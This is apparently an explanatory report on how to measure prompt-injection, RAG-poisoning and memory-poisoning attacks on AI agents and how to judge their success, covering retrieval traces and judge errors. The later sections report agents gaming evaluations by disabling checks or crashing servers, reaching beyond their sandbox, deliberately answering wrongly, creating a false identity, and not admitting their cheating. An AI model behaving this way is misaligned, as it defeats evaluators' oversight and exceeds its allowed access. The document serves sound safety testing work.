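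Suppose an attack succeeds 9% of the time against each of two email assistants. In the first, the planted document reaches the model in 60% of trials, and the model acts on it in 15% of those. In the second, the document reaches the model in only 10% of trials, but the model acts on it in 90% of those.

If an attacker finds a way to get the document into every search result, the first assistant's rate rises to 15% and the second's to 90%. The second assistant relies for protection on a search engine that nobody designed as a defence, so it most needs a limit on what the model can do after reading a document, such as a block on sending files to outside addresses. The first assistant's model offers some resistance, but more persuasive wording could raise its rate to as much as 60%. Its owner should start by limiting who can add documents to the folder and which sources the search may return.

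The two assistants also respond differently to repeated requests. Searching an unchanged store with the same query usually returns the same passages, so repeating a request may give the model another chance to act on the document without changing whether the document is retrieved. If retrieval of the document depends only on the request, repeating each request ten times would produce at least one success for 48% of requests to the first assistant but only 10% of requests to the second.

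A larger document store can widen the gap between the two assistants. Suppose the search returns the top five passages, so the planted document is included if no more than four others outrank it. If the number that outrank it follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, the average is about 4.2 for the first assistant and 8 for the second. Adding similar documents raises both averages in proportion.

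| Size of the store | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9% | 9% |
| 25% larger | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| Twice as large | 1.3% | 0.04% |

The second assistant's rate falls faster because its planted document was already further from the cut-off on average. The drop depends on the new documents competing for the same requests, so adding a million cafeteria menus would hardly affect a search for supplier contracts.

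### PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) was an early demonstration that a few planted passages can control answers drawn from a very large collection. The researchers tested three collections, which held between 2.7 and 8.8 million passages, with 100 questions each. For each question, they chose a wrong answer and added five passages supporting it. An embedding-based retriever called Contriever then returned the five passages it ranked highest. With the smallest collection, 96% of the retrieved passages were planted, and a system using Google's PaLM 2 gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions.

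In the same experiment, one weaker attack filled all five places every time but produced the chosen answer to only 3% of questions. Another was never retrieved, yet 2% of answers were still counted as the chosen answer. The planted text cannot have caused that 2%, so either the model gave those answers anyway or the scoring was wrong. Running the same questions without any planted text would measure this background rate.

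An attacker whose passages fill nearly all the places in the retrieved results has a large advantage. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) reports tests of the same attack with one planted passage and with five. Without a defence, the number of questions for which the judge recorded the attacker's answer rose from 35 of 100 with one passage to 77 with five in one collection, and from 42 to 59 in another. Most successes with five passages could be reproduced with just one of them, which suggests that the extra passages mainly gave the attacker more chances.

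*AgentPoison* (2024) extended such tests to agents that look up past examples before acting. The researchers planted 20 entries among 23,000 for a driving agent, four among 10,000 for a question-answering agent and two among 700 for an agent that handles health records. They tested embedding-based retrievers trained in two ways. Each request had to contain a phrase the attacker chose, so the retrieval rates don't apply to ordinary requests.

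On average, retrieval succeeded 81.2% of the time, the agent produced the target action in 59.4% of cases where retrieval succeeded, and the attack had its final effect 62.6% of the time. The product of the first two rates is only 48%, below the 62.6% end-to-end rate. The gaps are much larger for the health-records agent, where the product was 97% in one configuration with an end-to-end rate of 58%, and 7% in another with an end-to-end rate of 69%.

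These rates can't be multiplied together because they measure different events. Retrieval counted as successful only if every retrieved example was planted, though an attack might work with fewer. The end-to-end rate measured effects on the environment, such as a collision, not the agent's chosen action. A tester who wants to multiply two rates has to define "reached the model" and "succeeded" the same way for both.

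### Full searches with ordinary requests

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested whether natural requests would retrieve a single planted text. They ran 100 queries on each of 11 public collections, which held from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, using an embedding model that returned the top five results. The searches never retrieved injections written without regard to retrieval. Text optimised for retrieval reached the top five almost every time in most collections, and usually more than 80% of the time in the hardest ones.

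The size of the collection made no visible difference. Success depended on how closely the fifth-best genuine document matched the query, since the planted text had to beat that document to reach the top five. In the largest collection, the document's average similarity to the query was 0.75 when the planted text reached the top five and 0.82 when it didn't, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This may explain why *PoisonedRAG* reported 95% success in a collection of 21 million passages, while *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction in which success declined as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. In a very small collection, almost any added document may be the first to match the query closely enough to compete with the planted text.

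Chang and colleagues then tested agents on real emails from the Enron collection. The EchoLeak attack had already shown the risk of planted emails in a commercial product. The researchers had a language model generate ten ordinary questions from one user's emails, planted one email for each question and repeated the experiment five times. The search again returned five results. Some of the results for GPT-4o follow, including a comparison in which the researchers gave the agent the injection directly.

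| Attacker's goal and set-up | Planted email in the top five | Attack succeeded | Injection given directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a phishing link, basic text | 56% | 38% | 77% |
| Send a phishing link, optimised text | 100% | 84% | 77% |
| Run a malicious script, one agent | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Run a malicious script, several agents | 100% | 80% | 58% |

The basic phishing attack worked about 68% of the time when the email was retrieved (38 divided by 56), so it fell short of 77% mostly because of retrieval failures. The agents often reworded the question before searching, which made the basic text harder to find. In the script tests, retrieval was perfect both times, so the whole difference between 2% and 80% came from what happened after retrieval. Each figure is based on only ten questions, so smaller differences, such as 80% against 58%, are much less certain.

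These experiments used embedding search without a reranker. Yin and colleagues added a reranker when they tested seven attacks meant to make a shopping assistant recommend a chosen product. They used two retrievers, one that matched words and one that used embeddings, and ran 200 queries on each. For each query, they edited one product listing from an Amazon collection, re-indexed the collection and ran the whole search. The ten best listings went to the reranker, and the best five of those went to the model, Qwen3-8B, which recommended three. The table gives averages over the two retrievers for products that had ranked tenth before the attack.

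| Attack | Reached the reranker | Reached the model | Recommended | Recommended, if it reached the model | Recommended with first search bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 59% | 21% | 15% | 72% | 44% |
| Text refined by a language model, best of three | 95% | 68% | 54% | 79% | 50% |
| Text refined by a language model, weakest of three | 88% | 43% | 40% | 94% | 57% |
| Text computed from the model's internals, average of three | 75% | 4% | 1% | 34% | 2% |

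Bypassing the first search would have made the fixed instruction look about three times as effective as it was. Its edits made the listing match the query less closely, so 41% of the listings never reached the reranker. The best attack did slightly better with the search included, because its edits improved the match.

The model recommended three of the five products it read, so random selection would give a conditional rate of 60% in the fifth column. Rates of 72% and 79% are therefore only moderately above chance, and much of these attacks' success came from getting the product into the top five. The team tested one fairly small model, chosen partly because it was known to be vulnerable, so the rates may not hold for stronger models.

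### Tests that leave out one stage

Many studies give the malicious text directly to the model. *MINE* (2026), for example, describes a benchmark that assembles long contexts that already contain the injection. The browser tests by Anthropic and the agent-swarm experiments by Kurakin and colleagues also ensured that the agent would read the attack. Chang and colleagues point to less obvious cases, such as a user who asks about the latest email when that email is the planted one, or a document store that contains only the malicious text. None of these tests measures whether an ordinary search would find the attack.

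*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) counts an attack as successful when a planted rule reaches the model's context, whatever the model does next. Its "attack success rate" therefore estimates only the probability that the rule reaches the context. Readers could easily mistake it for the probability that the rule reaches the context and the model then follows it.

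Direct placement is still an efficient way to estimate the second probability. For the assistant with rates of 10% and 90%, 100 full trials would deliver the document to the model only about ten times. If nine of ten deliveries succeeded, the Wilson interval would be 60% to 98%. If the tester placed the document directly in all 100 trials and 90 succeeded, the interval would be 83% to 94%.

Text placed directly in the model's input has to match what the search would deliver, including where the splitter cut it, which passages surround it and its position in the results. When Yin and colleagues moved an attacked product from sixth to tenth place in the input, the model recommended it less often for every attack tested, by two to 14 percentage points. Testers can run a few full trials, search included, to check whether direct placement gives similar results.

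### What a retrieval trace needs to contain

A tester can interpret a failed trial only if they know where the document dropped out, so a retrieval trace should contain at least the following:

| Record | What a tester can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The query sent to the search, after any rewriting | Whether rewording lost the match |
| An identifier and a hash for each document and passage | Whether the planted text was intact and the same version as in other trials |
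| Ranks and scores before and after reranking | Whether the document narrowly missed the cut-off, and at which step |
| The exact passages given to the model, in order | Whether the model received the whole instruction |
| The state of the index: a snapshot or version, the embedding model and the search settings | Whether a later search is a repeat or a new test |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character almost certainly changes the code. Many systems log only the passages they return, so if a system returns five, a document ranked sixth looks the same in the log as one that was never indexed. The tester should therefore look up the planted document's rank and score when it is not returned.

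Suppose the attack on the email assistant fails in all 20 trials. The upper bound on the overall success probability is then 14%. If the traces show that the document reached the model in only four trials, the upper bound on the probability that the model acts on the document when it receives it is 53%. If the document never reached the model, the trials provide no information about the model.

Traces are just as useful after an attack succeeds. In its tests, *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) starts from a log of the passages used in the prompt to find the source of a bad answer. Without that log, an investigator would have to repeat the retrieval and hope that the document store had not changed.

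Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, ran 100 queries on an index of about 7,920 documents, added about 1,980 more and ran the same queries again. On average, new documents displaced roughly 20% of the original top 50 results, and the remaining ones stayed in the same relative order. New documents made up a fifth of the enlarged index, so a loss of about 20% is what one would expect if they were as relevant as the old ones.

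Changing the embedding model had a larger effect. For the same queries on the same 5,000 documents, any two of three models shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results. A planted document's chance of being retrieved under one model may therefore not predict its chance under another. If a supplier replaces the embedding model but not the language model, the tester needs a new series of full trials, though earlier direct-placement results may still be useful.

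### Stored memory and live web search

Some assistants save notes about a user and retrieve them in later conversations. *MemoryDojo* (2026) formally describes such a system as updating its memory after each session and reading the updated memory before the next one. Unless the tester restores the memory to its starting state before each trial, an attack that fails in trial 3 may leave a note that makes trial 4 succeed.

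Memory adds a third probability, because the assistant must first save the attacker's text. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the three stages separately for six models. The following results are for false memories meant to change an agent's later actions, where separate software manages the memory and the later request is on a related topic.

| Stage | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
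|---|---|---|
| The system saved the false memory | 5.5% | 82.5% |
| A later search retrieved it | 94% | 95% |
| The agent acted on it | 60% | 80% |
| Product of the three | 3% | 63% |

Nearly all the difference between the two models came from the first stage. Claude had saved too few false memories to give a reliable estimate for the later stages, so Pulipaka and colleagues tested those stages by inserting memories directly. Once a false memory was in place, Claude acted on it more than half the time, so its low overall rate would offer little protection if an attacker found another way to write to the memory. When the researchers combined the stages, the end-to-end rates for the six models ranged from 3% to 66% for related requests and from 0% to 5% for unrelated ones.

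The names of the measures can also mislead. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), "attack success rate" is how often the malicious instruction was saved, and "retrieval success rate" is how often a saved instruction influenced the agent's later behaviour. The success rate of the whole attack is the product of the two.

An attack can seem more effective than it is when the agent's memory is nearly empty. The health-records agent in *AgentPoison* originally had four stored examples, and almost every attack on it had a high success rate, so the researchers expanded the memory to 700 entries to make the test harder. A tester should start each trial with a memory about as full as a real user's and record its contents before and after the trial.

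With live web search, the tester cannot restore the starting state, because the search engine may change its ranking between trials and a website may change or remove a page. The trace should include the time, the full list of results and a saved copy of every page the agent opened. The tester can replay the saved pages to test the model's response under controlled conditions, and repeat the live search to measure how often a page reaches the model. That rate applies only to the period of the test. Publishing a real injection to measure it could expose other people's assistants to the attack. A harmless page on the same subject is safer, although it may rank differently.

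## Studies of judges and transcripts

A retrieval trace can show that the planted document reached the model, but a judge must still decide whether the attack succeeded. Running more trials narrows the confidence interval around the success rate but doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, so a large test with a poor judge can produce a precise but wrong figure.

### Programs, models and people as judges

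For the email assistant, a script can search each transcript for a call that sends the right file to the attacker's address. It gives the same result every time it checks a given transcript, and nothing written in the planted document can change how it scores the trial. However, it can score trials wrongly if its rule is poorly written. A script that checks only attachments will miss a trial in which the assistant pastes the file's contents into the message, and one that ignores tool results will count a message as sent even if the mail server rejected it.

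Other goals, such as getting useful help with a crime or slanting a summary with a planted document, leave no clear trace that a simple script could detect. For these, testers ask people to decide whether the attack succeeded, or use a model judge that reads the transcript alongside written criteria.

| Judge | Works best for | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Actions and exact values, such as a recipient's address | Misses outcomes its rule does not cover and accepts shortcuts that satisfy the rule |
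| Model | Questions of meaning across thousands of transcripts | Misreads refusals, parody and partial compliance, and may follow an injection in the transcript |
| Person | Ambiguous cases and checks on other judges | Works slowly, disagrees with other people and cannot verify every claim |

Model judges disagree with people fairly often about agents' behaviour. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by government institutes from several countries. In each of nine languages, two agents attempted 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Human annotators and two model judges decided whether the agents had acted safely. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

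The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, but stricter in Mandarin. Some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for clarification, which the annotators counted as a failure and some judges as a pass. In another case, a judge recorded that the agent had started the task but still classed the outcome as an outright refusal, which is plainly an error. Not every disagreement is an error, since the annotators also differed among themselves, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

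### How a judge's errors change the rate

A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it records as successes. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it records as successes. If the true success rate is α, the rate a tester should expect to observe is

observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems appear to differ. In their example, attacks actually succeed 50% of the time against both systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. The error rates below follow from those figures.

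| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| System B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

More trials would only make the false 14-point difference look more certain. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case from a jailbreak study, in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of responding safely for a harmful answer but rarely made this error on other models. They therefore recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each target system and attack method.

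False positives distort results most when real successes are rare. Suppose an attack on the email assistant succeeds in 1% of trials, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. In 1,000 trials, the judge would find nine of the ten real successes and record about 50 false ones. The observed rate would be 5.9%, and about 85% of the recorded successes would be mistakes. If a new filter stopped the attack completely, the observed rate would fall only to 5%, and the company might conclude that the filter hardly worked.

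Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found a real case of this kind in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. Their human annotator counted 48 successes in 1,040 responses to a jailbreak attack, a rate of 4.6%. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 58 responses, a rate of 5.6%, but only 13 of them were among the annotator's 48. The tool missed the other 35 successes and wrongly flagged 45 responses, and the two rates are close only because these errors nearly cancelled out.

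Repeated attempts make it more likely that a judge will record a false success for a scenario. If a judge has a false positive rate of 1% and its errors are independent, it will record at least one success in about 63% of scenarios after 100 attempts at each, even if every scenario is unbreakable.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

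α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

To estimate a judge's error rates, people label a calibration sample of trials that the judge has also labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a sample to correct the measured rate, and adds a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the calibration sample and the main test.

The calibration sample can easily add more uncertainty than the trials themselves. Suppose a judge records successes in 12% of 1,000 trials. In the separate calibration sample, it correctly flags 90 of 100 real successes and wrongly flags five of 100 real failures. The corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 8.2%. But the Wilson interval for five errors in 100 runs from 2% to 11%, and putting those limits into the formula gives corrected rates from 1% to 11%. Labelling more real failures would narrow that range considerably,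 but running another 10,000 trials would have little effect on it.

When the judge flags few trials, a tester can avoid much of this uncertainty by having people read all the flagged ones. Suppose they read all 120 flagged trials in the same test and confirm 78 as successes. That removes the false positives, but the judge may have missed successes among the other 880 trials. If people read 88 of those at random and find one success, the best estimate is about ten missed successes in total, with an interval from two to 54. The true success rate is then probably between 8% and 13%.

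*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends hiding the automated verdicts and the researcher's expected result from the people who provide the labels, to protect them from bias. The guide, whose contributors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, also calls for several raters on subjective questions such as harmfulness. It recommends repeating the validation whenever the judge model changes, since another model may apply the same criteria differently.

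### When judges do little better than chance

No correction works for a judge whose TPR and FPR are nearly equal, because its verdicts then contain almost no information about the outcome. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found judges close to that point. The study collected responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack, one of which was a direct request. Human labellers rated each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

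The team then tested four established judges on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in its text and 53% in a caption. Accuracy also depended on the target model. When the researchers asked directly for harmful content, one judge was right about 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

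These cases were unusually hard because, to save money, Schwinn and colleagues labelled only responses that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that make up most of an ordinary test. The four judges would be right far more often on a full set of responses. But testers count the flagged responses as successes, so errors among them directly affect the attack success rate.

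The paper reports its own data inconsistently. It gives the number of labels as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another, though the two batches it describes add up to 6,642. It also lists 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but swaps their percentages. If the counts are right, only about 22% of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful.

That percentage is StrongREJECT's precision, the share of recorded successes that are real. Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision for that attack, and in one comparison the attack with the highest rate, Best-of-N, dropped to the lowest. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 altered versions of a request, so the judge has up to 10,000 chances to make a false positive. The adjustment corrects only for false positives. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT judged safe, so there is no way to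 tell from the study how many real successes the judge missed.

Using several judges did not solve the problem. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, which suggests that they share weaknesses. Schwinn and colleagues propose collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first, because each additional response raises the chance that at least one is genuine.

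All of these judges assessed whether a text was harmful, so the results have little bearing on a script that looks for a completed call to a mail server. This is a good reason to define an attacker's goal as an action wherever possible.

### Ten verdicts instead of one

A model judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis and colleagues measured this in their jailbreak tests with two sizes of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. They first counted a success after one harmful verdict, then only after ten in a row, which is a version of the measure that requires success on all *k* attempts.

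Requiring ten verdicts lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations tested. The rate for PAIR, a jailbreak method, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

A stricter rule for success cannot raise the success rate, so only the size of the drop is informative. There was no drop when the judge's temperature was 0, but raising it to 1 reduced the ten-verdict rate by 15 to 54 percentage points. The largest fall, from 86% to 32%, was for a method called Crescendo. The paper's introduction describes this 54-point difference as an increase in single-verdict success, but the detailed results show a decrease under the stricter rule.

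The experiment therefore measures the judge's consistency more than the target's. Finding jailbreaks that work reliably would require ten fresh responses from the target, each judged separately.

The paper's inconsistent sample sizes make its smaller differences harder to trust. If each rate is based on only 50 results, the fall from 86% to 32% is a drop from 43 results to 16, which is still far too large to be chance, but a 12-point drop would be only six results. Both judges were classifiers from the same family, so a general-purpose model with written criteria might respond differently to temperature.

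Requiring unanimous verdicts can miss real successes, and the study could not measure how many without human labels. If a judge recognises a certain kind of real success 90% of the time, and its verdicts are independent, it will return ten harmful verdicts in a row for only 35% of such cases. Taking the majority of several verdicts avoids most of these misses. Neither rule corrects a mistake that the judge makes every time, and setting the temperature to zero makes a judge repeatable but not more accurate.

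### What the judge is supposed to look for

Judges also differ because testers have asked them different questions, often without saying so. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 did not define harm and only five developed their own definition. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judge model.

To see how much this matters, they applied eight evaluators from those papers to the same responses from two Llama models. One searched for refusal phrases and counted any response without one as a success. Three were classifiers, and four were prompts for GPT-4o. When one of the Llama models answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two classifiers flagged the story for violence, while the third and one of the GPT-4o prompts treated it as parody.

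The choice of evaluator could reverse a comparison between the models:

| Evaluator | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The human labels show no clear difference. The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation, which made the model look safer. The moderation tool made it look more vulnerable by wrongly flagging 34 of its responses. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. With the same scores from the same judge, the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more out of 5 counted as successes and 1.3% when only the top score did.

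One of the researchers assigned the human labels and sometimes could not tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Wan and colleagues therefore treat these labels as one stated standard, not as the truth. Their main recommendation is to state what counts as success, including whether the model only has to comply or must produce something that could actually cause harm.

Definitions of failure can also mislead readers of agent tests. In the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, an agent failed an injection task if it carried out any part of the attacker's instruction or refused the user's harmless request. Subtracting the pass rate from 100% would therefore overstate how often the injections worked. For the email assistant, a complete scoring rule has to cover messages that the server rejects, messages that contain only part of the file, and drafts that the assistant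 does not send.

### Invented leaks and broken tools

Even a correct verdict does not show how a trial reached its outcome. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a pass or fail result leaves out the evidence needed to interpret it. They recommend logging everything the agent did, along with the judge's input, criteria and decision, so that a reviewer can check both the behaviour and the verdict.

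A transcript can appear to show a leak that never happened, because a model may respond to an injection with made-up secrets, as Selvi warned. Seah and colleagues recorded hallucinations in their agents' outputs, including invented tool names and task details. A reviewer can compare the supposed secret with earlier tool results in the transcript to see whether the model had access to it. Testers can make this easier by placing a long random code in the protected file, since a model is very unlikely to guess it.

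The opposite error is to count a broken tool as resistance to an attack. Agents in the joint exercise failed about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, sometimes because the simulated tools were faulty. Annotators could mark a trial "NA" when a technical failure prevented them from telling whether the agent would have acted safely. Suppose an attack on the email assistant succeeds in ten of 100 trials, but in 40 of the others the mail tool crashes before the assistant can use it. The success rate is 10% across all the trials and 17% across the 60 in which the attack could have worked.

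Faults in the test can affect whole sets of results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that a log review uncovered a serious bug in the agent software for one benchmark, and it excludes those results from its analysis. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that caused a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on a set of programming tasks.

A flaw in the attack may also explain a safe result. In some trials of the joint exercise, the agent copied an injection from a web page or social media profile as if it were ordinary text and never treated it as an instruction. A table of results would have listed these trials only as safe. Seah and colleagues suggest that such trials show a need for more realistic injections.

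### CAISI's review of cheating

The most detailed evidence on accidental successes comes from tests in which the agent was the attacker or programmer, not the target. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a late 2025 CAISI post by Hamin and Edelman, describes a search through the agency's old transcripts for cheating. They define cheating as any case in which a model solves a task by exploiting a gap between what the test is meant to measure and how it works in practice. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

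| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of transcripts, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking puzzles with a secret string to find | Found the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a proper repair, for example by disabling a check | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version), attacks using known flaws | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

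In one of the CVE-Bench tasks, the agent had to use a particular flaw to make a server stop responding. GPT-4o overwhelmed the server with data instead. The scoring program checked only whether the server was still responding, so it recorded a success. The transcript is fair evidence that the agent could disable the server, but it provides no evidence that the agent could exploit the flaw.

Some CVE-Bench tasks had loopholes that several models found. Repeating those tasks would have produced more false successes and a narrower interval around the wrong success rate. A person who read a few of the successful transcripts could have found a loophole, but only if at least one transcript came from an affected task.

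CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a system of model reviewers that CAISI built because it had too many transcripts for staff to read them all. The first versions deliberately flagged far too much, such as every internet search. Staff read the flagged transcripts and refined the criteria. The reviewers became more accurate when their input also included the intended solution and whether the agent had succeeded. CAISI combined the verdicts of several reviewer models and used their disagreements to find unclear rules.

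Human reviewers confirmed every successful case of cheating that CAISI reported but may have missed others, so the percentages are lower bounds. The percentages are also unsuitable for ranking the models, because CAISI had collected the transcripts for other purposes, with different numbers of runs. Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. On Cybench, for example, every model tried at least once to guess the secret string, and none succeeded.

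The instructions were partly at fault because CAISI had not forbidden agents to look up Cybench answers online or required them to use the specified flaw in CVE-Bench. It has since added those rules, taken its coding tests offline and restricted internet access in its hacking tests.

More recent models behave in similar ways. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, UK AISI reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. A configuration error made one test impossible to complete. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. The score alone would have shown only that the model had failed.

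UK AISI also asked the models what they had done. They did not reliably admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. An agent's own account is therefore a poor substitute for the record of its tool calls. UK AISI has people review transcripts for cheating before it publishes capability results.

### Signs that the model suspected a test

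A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it does in use. Kirgis and colleagues quote a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions, and so should answer some incorrectly. In the joint exercise, an agent created a false identity and used it to submit an official application, while describing the task as a simulation that people should use responsibly. The agent may have been less careful because it suspected a test.

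Transcripts sometimes reveal how a model could tell it was being tested. Dubois and colleagues report that error messages in AgentHarm, a set of agent tasks, displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered this only later. Reviewers can search tool results for such clues, and the model's output for words such as "test", "scenario" and "simulation".

The absence of such words, however, is very weak evidence that a model did not recognise the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for its predecessor. If both figures for Opus 4.6 applied to the same trials, the model would have recognised the test in about 80% of the transcripts that did not mention it.

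Removing the trials in which the model mentions a test would therefore leave most of the problem in place. It could also bias the success rate if the model is more likely to mention a test when an attack is obvious. It is better to report the rate with and without those trials, then run a new series with the clues removed. If the two series give clearly different rates, the more realistic one is the better guide to deployment.

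### Which transcripts to show

Most reports have room for only a few transcripts. If the tester picks them by hand after seeing the results, readers cannot tell whether the transcripts are typical. A supplier might choose the clearest refusals, and a red team might choose the most alarming leaks.

Random selection by a rule fixed in advance prevents this. Suppose a tester plans 200 trials of the email scenario and writes down, before the first one, that the report will show three successes, three failures and three invalid trials, chosen from the numbered list with a stated random seed. If the series produces 60 successes, 130 failures and ten invalid trials, each success in the report represents 20 trials and each failure about 43. Readers need the total for each outcome, because equal numbers of examples would otherwise suggest that the attack worked about half the time.

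The report should also include the most severe case, since a random draw will probably miss it. The tester should label it as chosen for severity and say how they ranked severity, for example by the sensitivity of the leaked file. Without that label, readers may mistake the worst outcome for a normal one.

A small random sample also cannot show that rare problems are absent. If cheating affects 0.3% of transcripts, as in CAISI's Cybench results, someone who reads 50 at random has only a 14% chance of seeing a case. To find rare problems, Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at trials with tool errors, trials that nearly ran out of steps, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. They also advise checking some transcripts that the automated search did not flag. These cases help with diagnosis, but the tester should keep them separate from the random sample, because only that sample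 shows what a typical trial looked like.

The tester should keep all the remaining transcripts available for audit, including any too sensitive to publish. If the tester publishes a hash of the complete set when the series ends, an auditor can later confirm that nobody has removed or altered a trial, repeat the random draw and take a fresh sample. CAISI cites SWE-bench, whose public leaderboard includes transcripts, as an example of the benefit of open records. After users discovered that agents could find later fixes in a project's version history, outsiders could review the old runs and assess how much the loophole had affected the rankings.

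## Evidence from competitions, bug bounties and deployed products

In the experiments so far, a tester chose the scenarios and the number of trials. In a public competition, hundreds of people make those choices themselves, and a company running a bug bounty hears only about the attacks that somebody thought worth reporting. Both can find attacks that a planned series of trials would miss, but they make success rates harder to interpret because the effort behind each result depends on what people hoped to win.

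### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or healthcare in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a graphical interface in eight.

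Each scenario started partway through a conversation in which the user had asked for something harmless. The participant filled in one marked space in the outside data the agent was about to read, such as a product review or a comment in a file. Participants could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to provoke. The agent then had one turn, which could include several tool calls. The text always reached the model, so retrieval did not affect the results.

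To succeed, an attack had to cause the harmful action and hide it from the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions, and a model judge scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the model judge.

This double requirement affects comparisons between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the judge's check of the reply, for an overall attack success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had an overall rate of 0.5%, but only 24% of its harmful actions passed that check, so it must have carried out the action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate was about 17 times Opus's under the competition's rule, but only about eight times if the action alone counts. In the email scenario, the file has left the company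 whether or not the assistant mentions it, although an employee who learns of the leak can respond.

### The same successes as 3.2% and 12.8%

The competition separated attempts from submissions. In an attempt, the participant tried an attack and saw the agent's response but received no verdict. If the response looked promising, the participant could submit it to the judges.

| Denominator | Number | Share that the 8,648 successes represent |
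|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 271,588 | 3.2% |
| Submissions | 67,634 | 12.8% |

Dziemian and colleagues calculate their published rates per attempt. The rate per submission depends heavily on how well participants recognised a success before asking for a verdict, so it is a weaker measure of the models. But the rate per attempt also has a weakness, because it counts 203,954 unjudged attempts as failures. Most of them probably were failures, since participants had little reason to hold back a success. If 1% of them had met the rule, the overall rate would be 3.9% instead of 3.2%.

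After the competition, the team selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran each one once more against every model that could accept it. This produced a third kind of rate, the share of these reruns that succeeded. The first two rows below leave out four scenarios from a trial round.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
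| Successes per attempt in the competition | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 35% (13 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) |
| Successes when the team ran the selected attacks | 2.5% | 45% |

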